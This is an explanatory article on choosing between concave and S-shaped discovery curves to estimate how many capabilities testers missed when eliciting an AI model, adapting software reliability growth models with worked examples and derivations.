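# Choosing between concave and S-shaped discovery curves for AI elicitation data

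## What a discovery curve shows when testers probe an AI model

A discovery curve plots the running total of what a search has found against the effort spent searching. In AI evaluation, testers work on a model for days or weeks after its training has ended, looking for tasks it can solve. When they stop, the shape of their curve is one of the few guides to how much they have missed. A concave curve is steepest at the start and flattens from then on, while an S-shaped curve starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Fitting both to the same data can give very different estimates of how much is left to find.

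### Elicitation, and why the unfound part matters

Elicitation is work done after training to bring out what a model can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models, lists the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025). Testers can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it tools such as a command line or a Python interpreter, and generate several answers and keep the best. They can also put it inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop so it can take a series of actions.

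The gains from elicitation can be large. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a comparison on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, scored 33% with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. Stopping at light elicitation would have understated the model's score by almost half.

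Evaluators care about this because customers, and possibly criminals, will keep using the model after testing ends, and stopping early can hide what the model can do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks were solved only when testers raised the budget per attempt from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI warns that a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time at 50 million, which could put it over a threshold used in risk assessments.

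Testers have limited time, so an evaluation nearly always ends with some capability unfound. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports that METR, an independent evaluator, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of how long a task AI can complete, and gave the others lighter treatment. Evaluators would like to include with their results an estimate of how much capability they missed.

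### From a log to a curve

Suppose one engineer spends six days eliciting a model on a suite of 80 hacking tasks. Each day she changes the setup, runs the suite again and records which tasks the model solved for the first time. Each first solve counts as a discovery, and later solves of the same task add nothing. The log below is invented. Its last two columns give the heights of two smooth curves at the end of each day.

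| Day | Change to the setup | Newly solved | Running count | Concave curve | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain prompt and a command line | 3 | 3 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | Python interpreter | 4 | 7 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| 3 | Prompt asks for a written plan | 4 | 11 | 11.4 | 10.1 |
| 4 | File for notes between steps | 3 | 14 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| 5 | Five attempts at each task | 4 | 18 | 17.7 | 17.8 |
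| 6 | Second copy of the model criticises drafts | 3 | 21 | 20.6 | 20.7 |

The running count is the discovery curve. On the concave reading, the engineer was most productive on the first morning and found slightly less in each later hour, because the easiest finds went first. On the S-shaped reading, she began with a learning phase, when a tester finds little because she does not yet know how to work the model or because a fixable fault in the setup makes it fail (a spurious failure). Her pace then rose to a peak at the inflection point, which on this particular curve falls in the middle of day three. After that, she slowed down because fewer unsolved tasks remained.

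Both curves stay within 1.3 tasks of the running count, but they predict different totals, where the total is the number of discoveries expected after unlimited effort. The concave curve levels off at 60 tasks and the S-shaped curve at 30. With 21 tasks already solved, that leaves 39 to find according to the concave curve and 9 according to the S-shaped one. An evaluator relying on the S-shaped curve might reasonably stop, although by the concave curve's estimate she has found only about a third of the total.

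A few more days of work would not settle which curve is right. By the end of day nine the curves are at 28.0 and 26.2, still less than two tasks apart. The gap becomes hard to overlook only around day twelve, when they reach 34.1 and 28.6. The curves agree over the range of the engineer's data and diverge only beyond it, where the total lies.

This difficulty is general, not a product of the invented numbers. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves a version of it for estimating pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, when evaluators have made only n attempts per task and k is larger than n. The success counts determine only n statistical features, called moments, of how difficulty is spread across the tasks. Even an unlimited number of tasks would not determine more moments if each task still got only n attempts. Any estimate for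 larger k therefore depends partly on the family of curves the analyst assumed. The same is true of estimates of a discovery curve's total, so the choice of shape needs reasons beyond closeness of fit.

The total also depends on what counts as more of the same effort. A technique nobody had thought of by day six, or access to retrain the model, could let the model complete tasks that neither curve accounts for. It is safer to treat the total as the limit for this kind of elicitation on this suite than as a fixed property of the model.

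### Where the curves come from

Software testers developed these curves to decide when a program was fit to release. During testing they record each failure and repair the fault behind it, so the program fails less and less often, which the field calls reliability growth. Alan Wood, of the computer maker Tandem, described using system test data to predict how many defects remain in the software, and treating that number as a sign of whether the product is ready to ship. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) lists this use among several others, including forecasting how much more testing a project needs.

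A bug found in software testing corresponds to a task the model newly solves, and testing time corresponds to elicitation effort, measured in engineer-hours, attempts or tokens. The bugs left at release correspond to tasks that the model could solve but that nobody has yet seen it solve.

The comparison with software is loose in one important respect, because a capability stays in the model after a tester finds it, whereas a programmer removes the bugs they find. A software curve flattens because the program has fewer faults left. The model does not change during elicitation, and the elicitation curve flattens only because testers log each capability once. A software team can set aside the bugs it has fixed and worry about the remainder. Finding 21 tasks does not make the model safer, so the total matters to an AI evaluator at least as much as the number left to find.

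Both kinds of curve are usually paired with the assumption that discoveries arrive at random around an expected curve, written m(t). This is the average number of discoveries a team would make by effort t if it could repeat the same search many times. The number found in any stretch of effort then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of counts of independent chance events, with an average equal to the rise in m(t) over that stretch. Statisticians call this a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, where "nonhomogeneous" means that the average rate of discovery can change as the work goes on. Choosing between a concave and an S-shaped curve means choosing the shape of m(t), and the other assumptions are the same for both.

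An evaluator can also use the assumption to estimate how much scatter to expect. The variance of a Poisson count equals its average, so a day on which the curve predicts four discoveries can easily produce two or six. The two curves differ most in relative terms on day one of the log, when the concave curve predicts 4.1 discoveries and the S-shaped curve predicts 1.8. The engineer made 3 that day, and the probability of exactly 3 is 0.19 under the concave curve and 0.17 under the S-shaped one. The record for all six days is only about 1.2 times as probable under the concave curve as under the S-shaped one, so it is very weak evidence for the concave curve.

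In real elicitation, discoveries may not be independent. One repair to a scaffold can unlock half a dozen tasks in an afternoon, so discoveries come in clumps. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, note that records of AI failures in the field can vary more than a Poisson process allows. If elicitation logs do too, a calculation that assumes Poisson variation will make the evaluator too confident in whichever curve scores better.

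The National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015), a chapter written for the US defence department, judged that software reliability growth models have "at best, limited use" for predicting how reliable a system in development will become. Its main reason was that repairs sometimes introduce new bugs, so reliability does not improve steadily. That objection does not apply to a cumulative count of solved tasks, which cannot fall even when a change to the scaffold breaks something. The council also objected that the same software can look more or less reliable depending on how people use it. This problem does apply to AI testing, because a model can look more or less capable depending on which tasks and techniques the testers try.

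### Published work on elicitation curves

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a concave or an S-shaped curve to a log of evaluators' elicitation work, let alone compared the two. Existing work addresses only related questions.

The closest example is *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, which had five models work on 134 long tasks for 12 hours at a time and tracked the best score so far. Four families of S-shaped curves fitted the averaged scores almost equally well, with typical errors between 0.390 and 0.404 points on a 100-point scale. The group preferred one family partly because it had a theory of why scores would follow that curve, in which solving each part of a task helps to unlock others. These curves are S-shaped on a logarithmic time axis, but the published averages look concave when plotted in ordinary hours. The leading model, Claude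 Opus 4.8, scored 39.0 points after two hours and then gained 6.7, 2.4, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4 points in successive two-hour periods.

In *EdgeBench*, the AI agent is the learner and the setup around it stays fixed. *EdgeBench* shows that this kind of learning affects the result. On 17 tasks, one continuous 12-hour run reached 43.0 points, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts that shared no memory reached 36.1. These data cannot show whether human testers affect their own log in a similar way as they get to know a model.

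AISI's researchers have also drawn cumulative curves, again measuring effort by the model's own computation. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) plotted success against tokens on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, and warned that an apparent plateau can come from a cap on turns or a timeout rather than a limit of the model. AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats a score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test stops, and lists as an open question whether low-compute runs can predict the results of high-compute ones. On the hacking tasks of March 2026, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. This growth is concave but shows no ceiling within the range tested, so it gives no total to estimate.

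Ecologists use a different method to estimate how many species a sample missed. If many species appear in it only once, there are probably many more still unseen. The method suits AI models because a capability, unlike a repaired bug, can appear more than once. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied it to knowledge. They asked nine models 30,000 times each to name 20 mathematical theorems, checked the names against reference works, and used the frequency of rare answers to estimate how many more would appear in 100 times as many further queries. ChatGPT-3.5 named more valid theorems than ChatGPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 against 1,189). Across the models, the share of the estimated total already seen ranged from 19% to 84%.

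This method estimates how much remains undiscovered, and an evaluator who records repeated successes could use it. However, its assumptions determine the curve's shape. Li and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and assumed that each theorem turns up at its own constant rate. Under that assumption, growth in the expected number of distinct theorems can only slow, so the curve is concave from the first query. The assumption does not hold for a tester who improves her prompts every day.

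Reliability researchers have extended the software curves to AI failures. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) proposed this use and remarked that nobody had yet applied some of the curves to an AI system. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) fitted curves with a finite total to counts of AI failures. Pan and colleagues count retraining as the repair, which keeps the process close to software repair but makes it less like elicitation, where the model does not change. They also complain that AI incident records rarely say how much use a system had before it failed. An elicitation log that lists solved tasks without the hours spent on them would have the same defect.

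Existing tools for deciding when to stop an evaluation don't measure how much testers have yet to find. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a program that ends a run once the estimate of a model's score is precise or has settled down. In tests, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials. But hundreds of runs with a poor scaffold can give a precise score without showing how much better the model could do with a good one.

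Whether returns to elicitation follow any regular curve is unsettled. In an online discussion titled *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, a participant who had done a work trial at METR suggested fitting scaling laws to the quality of elicitation. If such laws hold, better scaffolds should bring diminishing returns, and a new one should rarely double the performance of a well-tested model. If they don't, a new method might occasionally make a model look ten times more capable, and a curve fitted to earlier work would not have predicted the jump. The participant thought diminishing returns more likely, but wrote that nobody knows yet and that finding out requires collecting the data.

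## The candidate curves and what each assumes about testers

Each curve with a finite total follows from an assumption about the detection rate, the chance per unit of effort that testers find a given item they have not found yet. Write a for the total, m(t) for the expected count after effort t, and b(t) for the detection rate at that point. The expected pace of discovery is the detection rate multiplied by the number of items left:

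m′(t) = b(t) × (a − m(t))

Hung-Cuong and Quyet-Thang start from this equation and also let the total change during testing, which would suit elicitation work where a new technique makes more tasks achievable. If the total is fixed at a, the solution is m(t) = a(1 − e^(−B(t))), where B(t) is the detection rate summed up to effort t.

Differentiating once more shows when the curve bends upward:

m″(t) = (a − m(t)) × (b′(t) − b(t)²)

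The slope rises only while b′(t) is larger than b(t)². At the current rate, finding a given item takes 1/b(t) hours on average, and the curve bends upward only while that average falls by more than an hour for each hour worked. Testers who improve more slowly than this still produce a concave curve, so concave data do not rule out learning.

| Model | Expected count m(t) | Detection rate b(t) | Inflection point |
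|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | a(1 − e^(−bt)) | b | None |
| Delayed S-shaped | a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)) | b²t/(1 + bt) | 1/b |
| Inflection S-shaped | a(1 − e^(−bt))/(1 + βe^(−bt)) | b/(1 + βe^(−bt)) | ln(β)/b if β > 1, otherwise none |
| Weibull | a(1 − e^(−(bt)^c)) | cb(bt)^(c−1) | ((c − 1)/c)^(1/c)/b if c > 1, otherwise none |
| Gamma | a × the probability that a gamma-distributed wait (shape s, rate b) is shorter than t | No simple formula; rises if s > 1 | (s − 1)/b if s > 1, otherwise none |
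| Logarithmic Poisson | (1/θ) ln(1 + λθt) | Undefined, as there is no finite total | None |

In the six-day log, the concave curve is an exponential with a = 60 and b = 0.07 per day, and the S-shaped curve is a delayed S-shaped model with a = 30 and b = 0.4 per day. At the end of day six, the exponential leaves 39.4 tasks undiscovered and has a detection rate of 0.07 per day, so it predicts 2.8 discoveries a day. The delayed curve leaves 9.3 tasks and has a detection rate of 0.28, so it predicts 2.6. The engineer can observe her pace, but two or three discoveries a day could mean that many hard-to-find tasks remain about as easily as that a few easy-to-find ones do.

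### A settled method

If the detection rate stays at b, its running sum is bt and the count follows a(1 − e^(−bt)). The pace, abe^(−bt), is highest at the start and then falls. Goel and Okumoto (1979) proposed this model for software failures in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, describe b as the detection rate for an individual fault. The model therefore makes the strong assumption that b is the same for every fault and every hour.

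A constant rate suits a team that settled its method before the record began. For example, engineers might bring a scaffold they tuned on an earlier model and spend the week running it repeatedly on a new suite. They are as likely to solve any particular unsolved task in their fortieth hour as in their first, and the pace of discovery falls only because fewer tasks remain. At a rate of 0.07 per day, that pace halves about every ten days.

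Goel and Okumoto treat the number of faults as random, with an average of a. An older model by Jelinski and Moranda has the same expected curve but a fixed number of faults, which seems closer to a suite in which the AI either can or cannot do each task. Miller's *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth* (1985) shows that a single record cannot distinguish the two models, because given the number of failures before testing stopped, the failure times have the same distribution under both. The models can still give different predictions, but the choice between them does not affect the shape of the curve.

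### Two waits before each discovery

In *S-Shaped Reliability Growth Modeling for Software Error Detection*, Yamada, Ohba and Osaki (1983) proposed a curve for error records that start slowly. The curve results if every discovery takes two waits in a row. In elicitation, for example, the AI might fail a task because of a fault in the setup. The engineer first has to notice the fault, perhaps by reading a transcript in which the model keeps trying to open a file it has no permission to read. She then has to fix it before the task can be logged as solved.

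Let each wait follow an exponential distribution with rate b. The engineer has completed both by effort t if she noticed the fault at some earlier point u and repaired it within the remaining t − u. Adding up over all possible values of u gives

∫₀ᵗ be^(−bu)(1 − e^(−b(t−u))) du = 1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt)

and multiplying by a gives the delayed S-shaped model. Its pace is ab²te^(−bt). Dividing the pace by the number of tasks left, a(1 + bt)e^(−bt), gives the detection rate, b²t/(1 + bt). This is b multiplied by bt/(1 + bt), the share of the remaining tasks whose fault the engineer has noticed but not yet repaired. The rate is zero at the start, when she has noticed nothing, and it approaches b late in the work, when nearly every remaining task is waiting only for its repair.

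The pace of discovery peaks at the inflection point, t = 1/b, when the share found is 1 − 2/e, or 26%. With b = 0.4, each wait averages 2.5 days, and the peak falls at day 2.5, with 7.9 of the 30 tasks solved. The model also predicts a very slow start, with 0.04 discoveries in the first hour of an eight-hour day, compared with 0.5 for the exponential curve. This fits elicitation poorly, because a plain prompt often solves several tasks on the first run. An evaluator using the delayed model should probably treat those first solves as a baseline and start the count after them.

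The 26% comes from assuming that both waits are equally long on average. If noticing a fault took ten days on average and repairing it half a day, the inflection point would come after about a day and a half, when only 10% of the total had been found. The curve would then be hard to tell from an exponential, and repair time would hardly matter to the choice of curve.

The same formula also has a different explanation. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) attributes the slow start to the time a tester spends studying the software, and *Improving the Testability of Object-oriented Software during Testing and Debugging Processes* (Khatri, Chhillar and Singh, 2013) attributes it to test efficiency that is still improving. A good fit therefore cannot show whether the tester was still learning or was waiting for repairs. The difference matters for planning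 the next evaluation, because faster repairs do little for a tester who does not yet understand the model.

The visible shape of the delayed curve also depends on when the record starts. If the engineer worked informally for two and a half days before opening her log, the log would contain only the part after the inflection point and would be concave from its first entry. An exponential curve with its beginning cut off is still exponential with the same b, but its total is smaller by whatever the testers had already found.

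Adding more stages makes the curve start even more slowly. Khatri and colleagues describe a family of models in which a simple fault takes one stage to remove, a harder one two, and a complex one three or more, and they add up the curves for each type. Fitting versions of this family to 298 bugs in SQuirreL SQL Client, a database tool, gave estimated totals of 313 to 555. The estimated number of bugs left therefore ranged from 15 to 257, depending on how many types of fault the analyst allowed and whether the model included a learning term.

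### Blockers

Ohba (1984), in *Inflection S-Shaped Software Reliability Growth Model*, tried to make the assumptions behind such curves more realistic, for example by allowing errors to depend on one another. Khatri and colleagues describe the resulting model as one in which testers cannot detect some faults until they have removed others. The equivalent in elicitation is a blocker, a fault in the setup that hides several abilities at once. For example, a scaffold that cuts off long outputs could make the AI fail every task that involves reading a large log file.

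Suppose that a share r of the items is within reach at the start, and that the share within reach grows in step with the discoveries, reaching 1 when testers have found everything. If the detection rate for a reachable item is b, then

m′(t) = b × (r + (1 − r)m(t)/a) × (a − m(t))

The solution is a(1 − e^(−bt))/(1 + βe^(−bt)), with β = (1 − r)/r. The overall detection rate, b/(1 + βe^(−bt)), starts at b/(1 + β) = rb and rises towards b. When β is 0, everything is detectable from the start and the model becomes the exponential.

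The slope is proportional to e^(−bt)/(1 + βe^(−bt))², which peaks when βe^(−bt) = 1, or t = ln(β)/b. This inflection point comes after the start only if β is greater than 1, meaning that fewer than half of the tasks were reachable at first. The share found by then is (β − 1)/(2β), which is always below one half. If b is 0.4 per day and a quarter of the tasks are reachable at the start, β is 3, the detection rate begins at 0.1, and the inflection point comes at day 2.7 with a third of the total found. If two thirds are reachable instead, β is 0.5 and the curve is concave throughout, even though the detection rate still rises by half, from 0.27 to 0.4.

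An "inflection S-shaped" fit may have no inflection point, and an evaluator has to check β to find out. Wood lists the same formula as a concave model, under the names of Hossain and Dahiya. Other labels vary too, so it is safer to compare formulas than names. Awasthi and Chaudhary give the delayed S-shaped formula under Ohba's name, and *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* uses "convex" for the group that Wood calls concave.

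In Wood's software example of a blocker, testers of an application may first run into operating system faults that have to be fixed before the application can run. Test hours accumulate, but the application's fault count barely rises because those faults belong to another product. Once the operating system works, the rest of the record looks concave.

Ohba's model fits elicitation less well than it fits software. In a program, the faults that testers count can be the same faults that hide others, so the running count is a reasonable measure of how much they have unblocked. In elicitation, the engineer counts solved tasks, but the blockers are faults in the scaffold, so her count is a worse measure of how much she has unblocked. She might solve ten tasks without repairing anything, or make one repair that makes twenty more solvable.

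A single large blocker also produces a different shape, two concave arcs joined at a corner. Suppose ten tasks are reachable at the start, another twenty need a network connection that the engineer repairs at the end of day three, and each reachable task has a detection rate of 0.2 per day. The expected pace falls from 2.0 tasks a day to 1.1, jumps to 5.1 after the repair, and then falls again. For software that gains a lot of new code midway through testing, Wood describes fitting a separate curve to each stretch and then adjusting the times as if all the code had been there from the beginning. That method would handle a single big repair better than Ohba's smooth curve.

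Khatri and colleagues credit another derivation of the curve to Kapur and Garg. It assumes that fixing a fault that has caused a failure also removes some of the remaining faults before they cause any failure. The equation has the same form, so again we cannot infer the mechanism from the curve's shape.

### Repeated attempts with a fixed setup

Learning, repair delays and blockers all make the detection rate rise. Without anything of this kind, the expected curve has to be concave. Suppose the setup never changes and the AI attempts every task in a suite k times. It solves task i with probability pᵢ on each attempt, whatever happened on earlier attempts. The chance that it fails all k attempts is (1 − pᵢ)^k, so the expected number of tasks solved at least once is

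M(k) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

The k-th attempt adds Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(k−1) to this number. From one attempt to the next, each term is multiplied by 1 − pᵢ, which is at most 1, so the sum cannot grow. The expected curve is therefore concave from the first attempt, however the probabilities vary from task to task.

Three tasks with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 show the pattern:

| Attempts at each task | Chance solved, p = 0.5 | Chance solved, p = 0.1 | Chance solved, p = 0.01 | Expected number solved | Added by the latest attempt |
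|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.190 | 0.020 | 0.960 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.271 | 0.030 | 1.176 | 0.216 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.651 | 0.096 | 1.746 | 0.049 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.878 | 0.182 | 2.061 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.634 | 2.634 | 0.004 |

Miller proves the equivalent result for continuous effort, where each fault causes failures at its own fixed rate. His condition is stricter than concavity, because the slope must fall, the fall must slow down, and all higher derivatives must keep alternating in sign. He notes that the assumptions fail when inputs change in a non-random way or have a memory, or when faults interact. In experiments at a NASA laboratory, a program with two bugs sometimes failed more often than the bugs' separate failure rates would suggest.

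An S-shaped expected curve therefore needs at least one of the following:

- **Learning.** The testers improve their prompts, tools or judgement, so the chance of solving a task rises as they work.
- **Dependence between discoveries.** One success or repair raises the chance of later ones.
- **Uneven effort.** A unit on the horizontal axis contains less real searching early on than it does later, as can happen with calendar days.

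Dependence between tasks can make the expected curve S-shaped only if earlier results affect later attempts. If the AI just tends to solve two tasks on the same attempts, the number of solved tasks varies more, but a task with chance p of being solved on each attempt still has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^k of being solved by attempt k, so the expected curve stays concave.

The proof applies to the expected curve, and a single log can differ from it. Even if the exponential curve for the six-day log were right, testers would make more discoveries on day two than on day one about four times in ten, so a slow first day is weak evidence of a learning phase.

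### Tasks of unequal difficulty

In the three-task example, the AI soon solves the easy task, leaving the hard ones. The average detection rate among unsolved tasks therefore falls, even though the AI and the setup have not changed. The exponential model holds that rate constant, so it cannot represent the long tail of hard tasks.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose an evaluator knows the expected counts after 10 and 20 attempts, 1.746 and 2.061, and draws an exponential curve through both. The curve levels off at 2.13, which would leave 0.07 of a task to find. The true total is 3, so 0.94 remains.

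An exponential curve drawn through the expected counts at efforts t and 2t can never err in the other direction when the rates are fixed. Let qᵢ be the chance that the AI has solved task i by effort t. A little algebra gives the exponential's total as

(Σ qᵢ)² / Σ qᵢ²

This is at most the number of tasks, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and equals it only if every qᵢ is the same. Fitting the whole record instead of two points would change the figures but not the cause of the error. The exponential model treats a slowdown as a sign that few tasks remain, when the remaining tasks may just be hard.

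The detection rate falls as the easy tasks run out and rises as testers improve, and these changes can roughly cancel. An exponential curve may then fit well even though it wrongly assumes that all tasks are equally easy to detect and that testers don't improve. If the testers stopped improving, the detection rate would change.

The length of the tail depends on how widely the rates vary. In one moderate case, the rates follow an exponential distribution and the expected curve is at/(t + h), where a is the total and h is the effort needed to find half of it. Testers then need 9h to reach 90%, whereas an exponential discovery curve with the same halfway point reaches 90% at about 3.3h.

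Miller places this case in a larger family, in which the rates follow gamma distributions. At one end all the rates are equal and the curve is exponential. As the family includes more and more items with tiny rates, it arrives at the logarithmic Poisson model of Musa and Okumoto:

m(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λθt)

Here λ is the initial pace of discovery and θ is a decay parameter. The pace after m discoveries is λe^(−θm), so each discovery lowers it by the same proportion. The pace tends to zero, but so slowly that the count grows without limit. Because the model has no finite total, an evaluator can use it to estimate how many discoveries a given amount of further work would bring, but not how many remain.

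The logarithmic model also fits the six-day log. With λ = 4.3 per day and θ = 0.02, it stays within 1.2 tasks of the running count and predicts about 15 more discoveries in another six days, compared with 13.5 for the exponential curve. However, it would pass 80 discoveries on day 46, and the suite has only 80 tasks. The discovery curve for a fixed suite must eventually level off, so the logarithmic model can at most approximate its early part.

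Wood makes a similar allowance for software, where the number of failures is finite in theory but programmers rewrite the code before anyone finds them all. Some evidence also supports the spread of rates that the model needs. Miller reports that when researchers repeatedly debugged the same programs, each successive bug's failure rate was a roughly constant fraction of the one before. This pattern leads to nearly logarithmic growth. AISI's hacking results show the same steady gain per doubling of effort, although the effort is the AI's, not the testers'.

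Miller also warns that a finite record can't sharply distinguish models with a finite total from models without one. Data from a finite collection of items with very unequal rates can fit the logarithmic model better than the model that produced them. Even a long concave record can therefore leave an evaluator with little idea of the total.

### One parameter from concave to S-shaped

The Weibull and gamma families include both concave and S-shaped curves, so an analyst can estimate the shape from the data. In the Weibull family the count is a(1 − e^(−(bt)^c)), and c controls the shape. At c = 1 the detection rate is constant and the curve is exponential. Below 1 the rate falls from the start, so the curve is steeper early on and has a longer tail than the exponential. Above 1 the rate starts at zero and rises, which makes the curve S-shaped. The share found by the inflection point is then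 1 − e^(−(c−1)/c), which is 15% at c = 1.2 and 39% at c = 2.

The gamma family generalises the idea of successive waits. A shape of s = 1 gives one exponential wait, s = 2 gives two, which is the delayed S-shaped model, and values in between give intermediate curves. The inflection point comes when testers have found 20% of the total at s = 1.5 and 32% at s = 3.

The families differ most in what they imply about late testing. A Weibull detection rate with c above 1 rises without limit, which assumes that testers never stop improving and so find the last items quickly. A gamma detection rate levels off at b, which seems more plausible for engineers whose knowledge of a model eventually stops growing. Two curves that look similar at the inflection point can therefore give different estimates of how long the rest of the search will take.

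Neither family covers a detection rate that changes direction. Nafreen and Fiondella, in *Software Reliability Models with Bathtub-shaped Fault Detection*, propose a rate that falls while testers clear superficial faults, stays flat for a time, and rises once they understand the code. An elicitation team could plausibly go through similar stages, making quick gains with obvious tools, then slowing down, then improving as it learns more. However, their formula uses the bathtub-shaped function in place of the accumulated rate B(t). In their worked example, which has 328 faults over 19 weeks, the detection rate implied by the fitted curve only rises, from about 0.026 to 0.052 per week. The example is therefore evidence that testers improved, and does not support the bathtub pattern.

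Miller's result implies that discoveries arising independently at fixed rates can produce a Weibull or gamma curve only if the shape parameter is 1 or less. A value clearly above 1 would mean that the detection rate rose for some reason, whether learning, dependence or uneven effort. An estimate of 1.2 with an uncertainty range from 0.8 to 1.6 would be consistent with either a concave or an S-shaped curve.

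## Choosing a measure of effort before judging the shape

Uneven effort is the easiest cause of an S shape to rule out, because the evaluator only has to replot the discoveries against a better measure of effort.

Suppose a model could solve 100 tasks in a suite, and each unsolved task has a constant detection rate of 0.02 per hour of engineering work. The true curve is then exponential in hours worked. The engineers work only 5 hours on the model in the first week because they are still finishing another project, then 15, 40 and 40 hours in the next three weeks.

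| Week | Hours worked | Total hours | Expected running count | New in the week | New per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 33.0 | 23.5 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 69.9 | 36.9 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 40 | 100 | 86.5 | 16.6 | 0.41 |

By week, the curve is S-shaped, with gains that rise until week three and then fall. By hour, the pace falls from the start.

Fitting the weekly counts would also give the wrong total. A least-squares fit of the inflection S-shaped model gives a total of about 93 tasks, which leaves 6 to find when the true number remaining is 13.5. The delayed S-shaped model gives about 175, which leaves nearly 90. The inflection model's error is harder to notice because its curve stays within about 1.5 tasks of every weekly count.

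If w(t) is the number of hours worked per week, the detection rate per week is b × w(t), so the condition for an upward bend becomes

w′(t) > b × w(t)²

The weekly curve bends upward as long as the team's hours grow by a larger percentage than the pool of remaining tasks shrinks. At 15 hours a week, this team finds the remaining tasks at a rate of 30% a week, but its hours more than double by the following week. The gains fall once the hours stop growing.

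Plotting discoveries by calendar week can also hide a real S-shape. Suppose a team's discoveries follow a delayed S-shaped curve with a total of 100 and an inflection point at hour 20. If the team works 40, 20, 10 and 5 hours in successive weeks, it makes about 59, 21, 6 and 2 discoveries. The weekly record looks concave because the whole learning phase fell within the first week.

### Three measures of test time at Tandem

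Wood's 1996 Tandem study tested this choice on real data. It covers parts of four software releases, which Tandem's quality assurance staff tested for 12 to 20 weeks each. For each week, Wood had the number of new defects in the two most serious classes and three measures of testing: calendar time, the number of test cases run, and execution time (the hours computers spent running the tests). Wood rescaled the figures for confidentiality, which does not affect the comparison between measures.

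Wood refitted the exponential model as the weeks went by to see whether the predicted total stabilized. For Release 4, the fit to calendar time produced no estimate until week 15.

| Week | Defects found | Predicted total, execution time | Predicted total, calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 39 | 48 | 457 |
| 16 | 39 | 48 | 178 |
| 17 | 41 | 50 | 125 |
| 18 | 42 | 51 | 101 |
| 19 | 42 | 52 | 85 |

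Another 9 defects were found in the first year after release, for a total of 51. The prediction based on execution time was almost exactly right, while the one based on calendar time was still far too high when testing ended.

The weekly counts may explain this. Testers found 19 defects in the first seven weeks and another 19 in the next seven, so the cumulative count was close to a straight line when plotted against calendar time, which gives no basis for estimating the total. But execution time rose from 3,593 hours in the first seven weeks to 6,471 in the next seven, so the rate fell from 5.3 defects per thousand hours to 2.9.

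Counting test cases also worked badly. For Release 3, it gave a final prediction of 132 defects, compared with 84 from execution time and about 81 found by the end of the first year. Testers had run many quick automated tests early, so the early test cases represented less testing than the later ones. Wood reports similar results for the other releases.

Using execution time still required judgement. Groups outside the main test team reported many of Release 4's defects, so Wood added their hours to the total. Wood did this while developing the model, before the first-year results were known, but a different choice of whose hours to count would have changed the curve.

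### Whether S shapes come from the calendar

The question is older than the Tandem study. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, writes that until 1975 modellers used only calendar time, and that the best-fitting curve varied from project to project. John Musa of Bell Labs then proposed execution time as the best practical measure of the stress that testing puts on a program. According to Lyu, using execution time made the models simpler and their predictions better.

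S-shaped curves therefore met with the objection that the S shape generally appears when calendar time is used, as Awasthi and Chaudhary say when they describe Ohba's work. They offer no data for this, but the four-week example shows how it could happen.

Other modellers responded by putting the effort inside the curve. Yamada, Ohtera and Narihisa (1986), in *Software Reliability Growth Models with Testing-Effort*, observed that earlier models tacitly assumed constant effort throughout testing. Their alternative uses a testing-effort function, W(t), which gives the effort spent by calendar time t. The exponential model then becomes

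m(t) = a(1 − e^(−rW(t)))

where r is the detection rate per unit of effort. Huang, Kuo and Lyu (2007), in *An Assessment of Testing-Effort Dependent Software Reliability Growth Models*, used a logistic function, W(t) = N/(1 + Ae^(−αt)), and subtracted its small starting value so that the count begins at zero. N is the total effort the project will ever spend, and the weekly effort rises to a peak at t = ln(A)/α before falling away.

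This combination can be S-shaped when plotted against calendar time even though r never changes. If rN = 2, as it does for 100 hours at 0.02 per hour, the inflection point comes when the team has spent 29% of its total effort. The curve also has a misleading ceiling, because it flattens when people stop working. Total effort never exceeds N, so about e^(−2), or 13.5%, of the faults remain unfound however much time passes.

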